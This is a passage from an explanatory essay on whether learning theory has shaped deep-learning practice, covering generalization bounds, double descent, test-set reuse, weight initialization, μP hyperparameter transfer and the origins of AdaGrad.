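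On ImageNet, removing all three regularizers cut test accuracy from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent. An 18-point loss matters to engineers, but the theory still has to explain why accuracy stayed so far above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance. Regularization also did not generally prevent memorization. With dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network still learned 91.18 per cent of the random labels, although the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them.

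### Why this defeats so many bounds

Without regularization, the small Inception network reaches zero training error on both the true labels and random labels. Its generalization gap therefore equals its test error, which is about 14 per cent on the true labels and 90 per cent on random labels.

Drawing an image and then picking one of the ten labels uniformly at random defines a distribution over labelled examples. A bound that holds for every distribution must hold for this one, so its value must be at least 0.90, the gap with random labels. If that value depends only on the class of networks, the training algorithm and the number of examples, it must also be at least 0.90 for the true labels, because none of these differs between the two runs. The real gap for the true labels is 0.14.

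This covers VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which describe the function class. The experiment almost directly measures Rademacher complexity, and the result is close to the maximum of 1. This also covers uniform stability, which is the most that swapping one training example can change the loss on any input, because it is a property of the algorithm. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, who co-wrote the paper, had recently published a stability bound of this kind.

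Training is not limited to a small, simple part of the class. If it were, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the random labels should have produced a high training error, and they didn't. The remaining option is a bound that depends on the labels, or on what the network learned from them.

The size of the weights was an obvious candidate for explaining generalization, but Zhang and colleagues found that smaller weights did not always mean lower test error, even in linear models. They fitted a kernel model exactly to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and got 1.2 per cent test error with no regularization. Preprocessing the images halved the error but raised the norm of the solution, a measure of the overall size of its weights, from 220 to 390. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reported that generalization still had no satisfactory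 explanation, despite a large effort since.

### Keeping only the networks that training finds

Much of that effort went into bounds that use measurements of the trained network, such as how far its weights have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how such bounds change with more data. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of nearly five. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples, but a bound that can grow with more data fails to capture the basic fact that more data reduces test error.

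Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the failure to uniform convergence, which requires a bound to hold for all candidate models at once. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. A few coordinates of each input indicate its class, and a huge number of others are random noise. Training takes a single gradient step from zero weights, which amounts to adding up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The learned weights have a signal part and a noise part. The signal part adds 4 to the score for the correct class on every input, and the classifier is correct when the total score is positive. The noise part is the summed noise of the training examples.

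With a thousand noise coordinates for every training example, the noise part typically shifts the score on a fresh input by only about 1 in either direction, because new noise in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to old noise. The classifier therefore makes about one mistake in 25,000 on fresh inputs. On a training example, the noise part adds about 32 to the score, because it was fitted to that same noise.

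If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and change nothing else, the score becomes 4 − 32, or −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. This mirrored dataset is exactly as likely a sample as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

So for almost any sample, the classifier trained on its mirror image has a true error near zero but gets the whole sample wrong. Its error on the sample exceeds its true error by nearly 1, which means any uniform convergence bound must be nearly 1 too. Considering only classifiers that training can produce doesn't help, because training on ordinary samples produces all of these classifiers.

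Nagarajan and Kolter saw the same thing happen with a real network. They trained one with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and it classified new points well. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training data.

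They state two limits of their result. It concerns two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from true error in either direction, though they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, usually written as one-sided, also fail in their examples. It also does not cover training with explicit regularization.

Other theorists found ways around this problem. Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro noted in 2020 that the trained model fits its own sample perfectly, so a bound need only cover models that also fit that sample. This excludes the mirror-image classifier, which gets the whole sample wrong. They showed that this approach works in a linear regression problem where ordinary uniform convergence fails. In the same year, Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed how to bound a simplified stand-in for the model and use the result to bound the original, including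 in an example based on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Both approaches make uniform convergence usable for simple models, but neither gives a useful number for a large network.

### Measuring how much the network learned

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, do depend on the labels. Before seeing any data, the theorist fixes a probability distribution P over the network's weights. After training, she picks a second distribution, Q, usually centred near the trained weights, and the classifier draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples,

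true error ≤ training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) )

where both errors are averages over Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. The formula closely resembles the finite-class bound, with KL(Q‖P) in place of the logarithm of the number of models. If P is spread evenly over a finite class and Q picks out a single model, the two are equal. But if many weight settings near the trained ones work about as well, Q can be broad and the divergence is much smaller.

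Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used this in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* to get the first informative bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Their task was to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They centred P on the random starting weights, trained the network normally, and then ran another 200,000 steps to find the Q with the best bound.

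For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144. Counting every 32-bit setting of those weights would have given about 10.4 million instead. The randomized network misclassified 2.8 per cent of the training images, so the formula above caps its true error at about 24 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy used a tighter version, which gives 16.1 per cent. Across six networks, the bounds ranged from 16 to 22 per cent. On random labels, the divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound to 135 per cent, which is vacuous, as it should be. A bound of this kind can therefore be used to distinguish training on real labels from training on random ones, which the older theory could not do.

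An engineer would still have had no reason to use it, because held-out images gave a bound of around 3 per cent on the same task. Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee also applies only to the randomized network, whose test error was 3.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the network that ordinary training produced. They were trying to explain generalization, and they say their bounds explain it only in part.

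### Bounds for language models

Another way to choose P is to assign a probability of about 2^(−L) to a model whose compressed file is L bits long. A network that fits its data and compresses well then gets a good bound. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces this approach from image classifiers in 2018 and 2019 to language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first such bounds for language models. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, from scratch inside a small random slice of the possible weight settings, so that it could be compressed enough for a non-vacuous bound. The bound guaranteed a next-token error of at most 96.41 per cent, so the model is right at least 3.59 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.002 per cent for random guessing.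 The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the normally trained GPT-2 was vacuous.

Those bounds counted each document as one example, because the tokens within a document aren't independent. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used a theorem for dependent sequences that let them count every token as an example. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they needed much less compression and could bound models that write good text. For Meta's LLaMA2-7B, which has seven billion weights, stored at two bits each, the bound on next-token error is 47.5 per cent. For the 70-billion-weight version it is 58.26 per cent, which is worse even though the larger model fits the text better.

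The change from documents to tokens also weakened the bound's guarantee. The guarantee covers how well the model would do if the next token after each passage in the dataset were drawn again, but not how well it would do on new passages. Lotfi and colleagues respond that many different tokens could plausibly follow most passages, so memorizing the dataset isn't enough to do well on redrawn tokens. They add that an estimate of performance on redrawn tokens closely tracks GPT-2 models' accuracy on other tasks.

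In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bounds and worked through a typical case. They measured loss in nats per token, a logarithmic scale on which a loss of 2 is like choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens. Their model has a training loss of 2, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20 training tokens per weight and three bits of storage per weight. The bound limits the generalization gap to about 1.8 nats, which guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8, like choosing among 45 tokens. Pure guessing would give a loss of about 11. The guarantee is informative, but the actual gap is tiny when a model sees its data only once or a few times.

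*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) tightened the bounds by compressing a model into a record of how to retrain it. A "student" model generates possible training texts, a "teacher" model that has learned from real data chooses among them, and the compressed file stores only the choices. Recording these choices takes few bits when the two models' predictions are already similar, so the file needs around one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. Using one bit per weight in Finzi and colleagues' example reduces the gap from 1.8 to roughly 0.7 nats. The bounds also tighten as models grow, and they correctly predict that a model will start to overfit if it trains on the same text many times.

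All these language-model guarantees apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original, a restriction that *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) stresses. This matters less when people run the compressed version, as they often do with models stored at four bits per weight. But Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student, and computing it takes more than twice the arithmetic of ordinary training unless saved copies of the teacher already exist.

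These bounds don't seem to have changed how anyone trains a model. Finzi and colleagues say they sought "high-level understanding rather than algorithmic intervention", and Qiu and colleagues leave it to future work to improve training with their bounds. The bounds are also far from a safety guarantee, because they limit an average over tokens, which rare dangerous outputs would barely change. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the quality of the text a model generates may be more relevant than its loss on natural text.

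### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error falls as a model gets bigger, reaches a minimum, and rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern they called double descent. The error often peaks at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, use curve fitting to explain how a model can fit noisy data exactly and still generalize. If a curve has as many coefficients as there are points, only one curve passes through all of them, and it usually swings wildly between them. With more coefficients than points, infinitely many curves fit, and gradient descent started from zero settles on the one with the smallest coefficients. In their example, complicated terms need larger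 coefficients to have the same effect, so this curve consists mostly of simple terms, and small amounts of the complicated ones absorb the noise.

Lavie and colleagues also draw practical advice from it. Small models did well only with just the right number of coefficients, whereas any sufficiently large number worked. They call a model with more parameters than data "the only feasible approach" when the model is expensive and a company will train it only once.

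It is hard to find a decision that double descent changed. Engineers were training networks with more weights than examples years before 2018, and Zhang and colleagues' networks had more than 20 weights per image. Large language models don't clearly have more weights than examples. The standard recipe that Finzi and colleagues assume uses 20 tokens per weight, so these models have fewer weights than examples if each token counts as an example. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues also showed in 2020 that well-tuned regularization can remove the peak in test error, at least in some linear models, so a careful engineer may never see it. Double descent explained why engineers could safely use more weights than examples, and it corrected a textbook account that implied they shouldn't.

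### Can any measure pick the better network?

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 image networks. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained every network to the same loss. They then compared pairs of networks to see how often the one with the higher value on a measure also had the larger generalization gap. They scored more than 40 measures this way, on a scale from −1 (reversed ranking) to 1 (perfect agreement), with 0 meaning no relationship.

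A single overall score can mislead, because a measure that used only a network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one choice and averaged the results, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

Many measures based on the size of the weights had negative scores. One of the worst came from a well-known bound that multiplies together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. An engineer who used it to choose between networks would tend to pick the worse one. Measures of sharpness, which is how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best. Some of these came from PAC-Bayes bounds. Dziugaite, Roy and others argued the following year that averages like these can hide cases where a measure fails badly, so even the best measures may not be reliable.

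Two of Jiang's co-authors, Behnam Neyshabur and Hossein Mobahi, later developed sharpness-aware minimization with Pierre Foret and Ariel Kleiner in 2020. At each step, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours solutions where nearby weights also have low loss. The method needs about twice as much computation per step, and it improved accuracy on several image benchmarks. It was motivated by a PAC-Bayes bound, so it seems to be the kind of example sceptics ask for, a modern training method that came from a generalization bound.

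The PAC-Bayes bound behind sharpness-aware minimization probably doesn't explain why the method works. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion pointed out in 2022 that the bound concerns random changes to the weights, while the method uses the worst change it can find, and random changes help less. The gains also depend on finding that worst change separately for small groups of examples, although the bound concerns the training set as a whole. In 2023 they and others reported that sharpness often fails to predict generalization in modern networks and can simply reflect the learning rate. Theory suggested the method, much as the weak learning question suggested boosting, but the bound is less closely connected to the method than the proof behind boosting, which covered the algorithm people used.

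### Reusing the test set

Engineers could choose between networks more simply, by testing them on held-out data. Theorists relied on such tests too. Zhang and colleagues needed CIFAR-10's test images to show that their networks generalized, and Dziugaite and Roy used held-out digits to show how loose their own bounds were. With 10,000 test images, the margin of error for one of Dziugaite and Roy's networks was half a percentage point.

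That margin assumes the test data had no influence on the model. But researchers have reported results on the same public test sets for years, and each new design builds on whatever scored well before. Comparing many models on the same examples widens the margin only slightly if all the models were fixed in advance, but can widen it far more if later models depend on earlier scores. For example, if someone submits a thousand sets of random yes-or-no answers, reverses the sets that score below 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote across all of them, the vote will score about 60 per cent on those test examples and 50 per cent on new ones.

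Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a theory of this problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They proposed that researchers should never see the test score directly. Instead, a program would report the training score if the two scores were within a set threshold of each other, and the test score plus random noise if they were not. They proved that a test set protected this way stays reliable through many more rounds of reuse.

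For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Years of reusing the old test sets, which theorists had warned about, does not seem to explain the drop. If it did, the newest models should have lost most of their lead on the new images. Instead, the ranking stayed almost the same, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

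Roelofs and a different group of colleagues then examined more than a hundred contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on one test set while the organizers use another to decide the final ranking. They found little sign of substantial overfitting. One likely reason, which Horia Mania and colleagues proposed the same year, is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances to get a high score by luck.

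Dwork's warning was mathematically correct, and it would matter if a competitor were trying to cheat. But ordinary researchers rarely behave like the person submitting random answers, and the proposed safeguard seems to have had little use in machine learning. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop in accuracy came from small differences in how people selected the new images, which made them slightly harder. Neither the held-out bound nor any correction for reuse covers such differences.

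## Does theory set the hyperparameters of large models?

Engineers can use a held-out test to pick the better of two finished networks, but a company training a very large model can usually afford only one full run. Before that run, engineers have to choose the hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust. These include the width of the layers, the size of the random starting weights, and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A bad choice can waste the whole run. Theorists have had more success with these choices than with generalization, starting with the size of the random weights.

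### Starting weights

Each unit in a network multiplies n inputs by n weights and adds the results. If the weights start as independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v, the mean square of the sum is nv times the mean square of the inputs. With v = 1/n, the signal would keep its size from layer to layer. But most networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. About half the values are negative at the start of training, so this halves the mean square at each layer, and after 50 layers it has fallen by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The error signal that travels back through the layers during training shrinks in the same way, so the early layers barely learn. A variance of 2/n cancels the halving, while 4/n would make the signal grow by the same factor of 10¹⁵ over 50 layers.

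In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out how to scale the starting weights for units that pass their values on unchanged. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues corrected the scale for ReLU units. Until then, many people drew every layer's weights with a standard deviation of 0.01, and image networks with more than about eight convolutional layers were hard to train. To get around this, one team trained a shallower network first and used its weights to start the deeper one. He, Zhang and colleagues calculated that in one of that team's networks, which had ten convolutional layers, a standard deviation of 0.01 made the error signal about 17,000 times too small by the time it reached the second layer.

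They then compared the two formulas. A 30-layer network learned with variance 2/n but didn't learn at all with 1/n. A 22-layer network learned with either, though it started improving sooner with 2/n. With 14 layers, the error rates on ImageNet were almost identical, at 33.90 and 33.82 per cent. The correction made it possible to train deeper networks, but it didn't make a given network noticeably more accurate. He and colleagues also departed from their own formula in the last three layers, using smaller initial weights because the pixel values in their images were so large.

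The widely used neural network libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow scale the starting weights with formulas of this kind by default. This is a clear case of theory setting a design value, though a few months of experiments might have found similar values. Mishkin and Matas (2015), in *All you need is a good init*, chose the scale by measurement. They passed data through the network one layer at a time and rescaled each layer's weights until its outputs had a variance of one. The method needs no algebra, works for several kinds of unit, and gave test accuracy at least as good as the standard methods, but it came five years after Glorot and Bengio's calculation.

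Researchers at Google Brain and Stanford extended the calculation by asking whether different inputs stay different as they pass through the layers. Ben Poole and colleagues showed in 2016 that a deep network with small random weights maps all its inputs to nearly the same output, while one with large random weights drives even near-identical inputs apart. Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the error signal vanishes in the first case and explodes in the second. They also predicted that training fails when a network is deeper than a few times the number of layers over which differences between inputs survive. The predicted depth limit is infinite at the boundary between the two cases. For ReLU networks, this boundary is He's weight variance of 2/n.

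In 2018 Lechao Xiao, Schoenholz and others used this theory to train a plain convolutional network with 10,000 layers. The result was strong evidence for the theory, but engineers had little use for it because they had been training networks with more than a hundred layers since 2015 by adding skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged.

### Batch normalization

Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy at Google had meanwhile found another way to control the size of signals. Their 2015 method, batch normalization, takes each unit's values across the current batch of examples, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. With it, one image network matched its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps, and the method soon became standard in image recognition.

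Ioffe and Szegedy thought batch normalization worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", in which the outputs of the early layers keep changing as those layers learn, so the later layers have to keep adapting. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by adding random noise after each normalization step, with a mean and variance that kept changing. This made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalization, but the noisy network still trained faster than that one, and about as fast as one with ordinary batch normalization. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalization makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step.

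That explanation is also incomplete. In 2019 Greg Yang, Schoenholz and others calculated that batch normalization makes gradients explode at the start of training in very deep networks without skip connections, whatever the variance of the starting weights.

Batch normalization was one of Ali Rahimi's examples in his 2017 alchemy talk. He said everyone used it and repeated that it reduced internal covariate shift, but he wanted a theorem or an experiment showing that this mattered, or at least a definition of the term. He thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems used in health care. LeCun replied that engineering usually comes before theory, as telescopes came before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics.

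Both had a point. People could use batch normalization without waiting for the right explanation, and the explanation most people repeated was wrong. A wrong explanation of why a system is safe would be more serious, because the failure might not show up until someone relied on the system.

### Two kinds of infinitely wide network

Engineers make models bigger partly by widening their layers, and a learning rate that works for a narrow network may fail in a wide one. Theorists study this by letting the width go to infinity. If a network's behaviour converges as its width grows, all sufficiently wide networks behave like the limit and therefore like one another.

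Greg Yang and his co-authors give a toy example of a network with one input, n hidden units without ReLU, and one output. Each hidden unit has an input weight of typical size 1 and an output weight of typical size 1/√n, as the 1/n rule for variances requires. The network's output is its input times the sum, over the hidden units, of the product of each unit's two weights. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θ times each input weight to the matching output weight, and θ times each output weight to the matching input weight, where θ depends on the error. The sum therefore changes by about θ times the sum of the squared input weights, or about θn. This change grows from about 256θ at width 256 to about 8,192θ at width 8,192, so the output of a wide network blows up.

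One remedy is to divide the learning rate by n. The output then changes by about θ at any width, but each input weight changes by only about θ/n^1.5. At width 10,000 that is a millionth of θ, while the weights themselves are typically of size 1. In the infinite limit, the features (the quantities that the hidden units compute from the input) keep their random initial values, and the network learns only by combining them differently. Arthur Jacot and colleagues had described this limit in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that such a network behaves like the kernel methods behind support vector machines, with a kernel fixed before training starts.

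This made deep networks much easier to analyse, but it left out their ability to learn useful features, which is why people use them and why companies pretrain them. Yang and Hu (2020) proved in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that in this limit, a network's features after pretraining are essentially the ones it started with. When they computed the limit for Word2Vec, an early method for representing words as lists of numbers, the names of American cities and states were scattered at random. In real networks, the names separate into two groups, and they separate more cleanly as the width grows.

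The other remedy is to start the output weights at size 1/n, divide their learning rate by n, and multiply the learning rate of the input weights by n. The change in the output still doesn't depend on the width, but each input weight changes by about θ as well, so even an infinitely wide network learns features. Several groups described this limit in 2018 for networks with a single hidden layer, and Yang and Hu extended it to networks of any depth.

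They also proved that a network's limit either learns features or has a fixed kernel, provided that the starting weights and learning rates scale as powers of the width and the network neither blows up nor gets stuck. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), by Yang and Etai Littwin, extended the result to optimizers such as Adam, which most large language models have been trained with. Yang and Hu singled out one of the scalings that allow feature learning, the maximal update parametrization (μP), which lets every layer change as much as it can without anything blowing up.

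Yang's technique for computing these limits, Tensor Programs, represents the whole training run as a list of matrix multiplications and functions applied to one number at a time. In a very wide layer, the units' values behave like independent draws from one distribution. A theorem describes how each operation on the list changes that distribution, so applying it to each operation in order gives the behaviour of the trained network. Poole and Schoenholz had done a similar calculation for signals passing through an untrained network.

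### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Under Adam, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. In a network of width n, each hidden unit adds up n weighted inputs. The contributions of the random starting weights partly cancel, so their total effect grows only as √n. The changes from training line up with the inputs and don't cancel, so their total effect grows in proportion to n. To keep that effect the same at every width, the learning rate of the hidden layers has to fall as 1/n.

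Suppose an engineer finds that a learning rate of 0.01 works best at width 256. A model of width 8,192 is 32 times wider, so under μP its hidden layers get a learning rate of 0.01/32, or about 0.0003. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each token, doesn't add anything up across the width, so its learning rate stays at 0.01. μP also uses smaller starting weights for the output layer and a different scaling inside attention, the part of the model that combines information from different tokens. The engineer still has to find the original 0.01 by trial and error, but can do so on a model that costs far less to train.

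Yang, Hu and colleagues, from Microsoft and OpenAI, tested the idea in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). The best learning rate for a small image classifier shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192 under the usual scaling, but was stable under μP.

They also compared the two approaches on a German-to-English translation model. With the same computing budget, they could try five combinations of settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. They repeated each search 25 times. The median scores were close, at 35.00 for tuning the full model directly and 35.33 for copying settings from the small model using μP, on a scale that measures overlap with human translations. But an unlucky search did much less harm with μP, which scored 35.27 at the 25th percentile, compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

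Two larger tests attracted more attention. To choose hyperparameters for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, the team tried 256 combinations on a model with 13 million weights. The whole search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large trained with the chosen settings beat a well-tuned published version, with a test loss of 1.683 against 1.731. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, the team tuned a model with 40 million weights, using 7 per cent as much compute as the final run. The resulting model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 model twice its size.

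The team reported two flaws in the GPT-3 comparison. They retrained the 6.7-billion-weight model with its original settings as a baseline, but mistakenly used a different form of attention. The μP model also kept diverging, so they switched it to higher-precision arithmetic than the baseline used. The translation experiment is better evidence because both methods had the same budget and model.

It is also unclear why the method works so well. To be useful, it needs a small model that is wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but that still performs worse than the large model. The theory shows that the best learning rate and the performance both converge as width goes to infinity, but not that the learning rate converges first. It also assumes a width far larger than the number of training steps, the reverse of real training runs. Simon and colleagues, who count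 μP among their field's main successes, accept that the theory "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". Soufiane Hayou has since published a proof that the best learning rate transfers, but only for networks with linear units.

### Who uses μP?

The chip company Cerebras said in 2023 that it had trained some of its Cerebras-GPT models with μP, and the Chinese developers of MiniCPM said in 2024 that they had used Tensor Programs to choose settings. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest models known to have been trained this way have 13 billion weights or more, which is small by current standards.

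The evidence for the largest developers is indirect. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cites "Tensor Programs V", which several OpenAI employees co-wrote, but doesn't say whether GPT-4 used μP. Yang co-founded xAI. Meta said in 2025 that it had trained Llama 4 with MetaP, a method for choosing each layer's learning rate and starting weights so that the choices carry over to larger models. This sounds like μP or a related method, but Meta didn't explain how it worked.

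Other developers have trained large models without μP. In 2024, DeepSeek fitted a formula for the learning rate to the results of small training runs. NVIDIA tuned its Nemotron-H models separately at each size, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The companies with the strongest models publish little about their training, so outsiders can't tell how common μP is among them.

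### Does it still beat the alternatives?

Lucas Lingle independently tested μP on models of up to ten billion weights in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) and found that it usually worked. But the original theory covers only width, and engineers who scale up a model also add layers, use larger batches and train for longer.

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) combines rules for adjusting hyperparameters as each of these changes. The Apple team derived the rules for batch size and training length by modelling training as a continuous random process, which real training approximates in small steps. The learning rate should double if the batch is four times as large, and halve if there is four times as much data. They then tuned a model with 50 million weights, using separate settings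 for 13 types of component. A model that used the same settings for every component needed 2.3 times as much training to do as well. When they carried the settings over to a run with about 600 times as much computation, the advantage fell to 1.32 times, which would still save a lot of money on a large run.

The strongest challenge came in January 2026 from *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* by Zhou, Xing and colleagues. They trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion weights at various learning rates, then fitted a formula that gives the best rate for any model size and amount of data. They used the formula to set a single learning rate for all of a model with 12 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion are active for any one token, and trained it on 500 billion tokens. This model consistently outperformed one whose settings came from μP, with extensions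 for depth and training length.

In a smaller pair of models, with 4 billion weights each, the model with the fitted rate scored 43.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the μP model scored 42.2 per cent. On a Chinese counterpart of the test, the scores were 42.8 and 40.6 per cent. The differences are modest, but the fitted rate was also simpler to use.

Zhou and colleagues think that newer designs have removed much of the problem μP was meant to solve, which would make part of the theory unnecessary. Many current models use QK-norm, a relative of batch normalization that normalizes the queries and keys inside attention. With QK-norm, the attention scores that had blown up with width in the 2022 experiments stayed stable under ordinary scaling. When they left it out of the calculation, the scores blew up again.

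Their result doesn't show that μP's rule for width is wrong. They tested only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. Their μP runs also combined rules from several papers, and any of those rules could be at fault. For example, they used the Apple team's rule for training length, which halves the learning rate when the data quadruples, whereas their own formula lowers it by 39 per cent.

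*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested which parts of μP matter. It identified four differences between μP and ordinary scaling under AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and tried all 16 combinations on models of up to about a billion weights. Almost all the benefit came from the embedding layer's learning rate. The paper's version of ordinary scaling lowers every layer's learning rate as the model gets wider, which makes the embedding layer learn too slowly and, surprisingly, makes training unstable. Keeping the embedding layer's rate constant worked as well as full μP. Lowering that rate in a μP model made training unstable again.

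An engineer could therefore replace μP with a one-line correction. But the theory had prescribed that correction, for the right reason, years before anyone isolated it by experiment. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who searched for separate learning rates for the embedding layer and three other parts of their models and gained almost nothing. Design differences, such as QK-norm, may explain the disagreement.

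Two other tests raise doubts about how well anyone understands when μP will work. Engineers usually check that they have programmed it correctly by training models of several widths for a few steps and confirming that the signals inside them change by similar amounts. Chickering and colleagues applied μP to grouped-query attention, a memory-saving design that Llama 3 and many other models use. Their models passed the check, but the best learning rate shifted when they changed how many parts of the model shared the same attention values. They derived a correction that fixed most of this, though they still advise caution. Seo and colleagues tested models that combine attention with state-space layers, which carry a running summary through the text. The theorems behind μP don't cover these layers and the models failed the check, yet the best learning rate stayed the same from width 256 to width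 2,048. A version of μP that other theorists had derived for state-space layers did worse. Seo and colleagues mostly tried learning rates that differed by a factor of about three, so they could have missed smaller shifts.

μP is still the best modern example of theory fixing a design value. It told engineers to do something they weren't doing, and it gave them usable numbers. But a company can now get similar or better results by fitting a formula to small runs.

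Lawrence Chan, the blogger who wrote the retrospective on Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiments, responded to Simon and colleagues' case for "learning mechanics" in *Quick Paper Review*. He called μP the notable exception in a field with few practical results, but thought people could have found it by experiment or from a simple toy model. He also reported that engineers he had talked to had not found such theories useful for language models. The toy network above supports his view that a toy model could have led to μP, although a short derivation is easier to find once someone has worked out the answer.

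Within days, Chan decided he had been too harsh. He had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement, but on rereading the literature he realized that Yang had built on the work of Poole, Schoenholz and others. A group of researchers had been making cumulative progress, and experiments had confirmed their predictions. He still thought a theory of why large networks generalize was a long way off. His change of mind is a reason to expect more from this line of research, but the engineers had told him only that they weren't using it, and his new opinion isn't evidence against that.

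## Did today's optimizers come from theory?

The learning rate that engineers rescale with μP is a setting of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. That rule has usually been Adam or its variant AdamW, and since 2025 some developers have switched to a newer one, Muon. Adam and Muon both derive from earlier methods that theorists designed so that they could prove something about them. In both cases, researchers later found a fault in the theory, and engineers kept using the method.

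### Regret and AdaGrad

Online learning theory is about a learner who has to make one choice after another without knowing what comes next. In round t the learner picks a setting x_t, then sees a loss function f_t and pays f_t(x_t). Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total for the best single setting, picked with hindsight:

R_T = Σ f_t(x_t) − min_x Σ f_t(x)

where both sums run over T rounds. If the learner has lost 130 after 100 rounds and the best fixed setting would have lost 120, the regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. The theory doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption, and an adversary may even choose the losses. In 2003 Martin Zinkevich proved that for convex losses, gradient descent with steps that shrink as 1/√t has regret that grows no faster than √T. With a hundred times as many rounds, the cap on regret is only ten times higher, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

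Training a model fits this picture if each batch of examples counts as a round. Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011), in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*, used this picture to design AdaGrad, which gives each weight its own step size. AdaGrad divides the learning rate α by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Suppose a spam filter has one weight for a word that appears in every message and another for a word that appears in one message in a hundred. If each appearance produces a gradient of size 1, then after 10,000 messages the common word's weight moves by α/100 each time the word appears, and the rare word's weight moves by α/10. The larger steps are useful because rare words are often the informative ones.

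With sparse data of this kind, the regret bound's dependence on the number of weights d can drop from √d to ln d. For a million weights, that is a drop from 1,000 to about 14, ignoring constants. AdaGrad clearly came from theory, because its inventors were looking for a rule with a lower regret bound.

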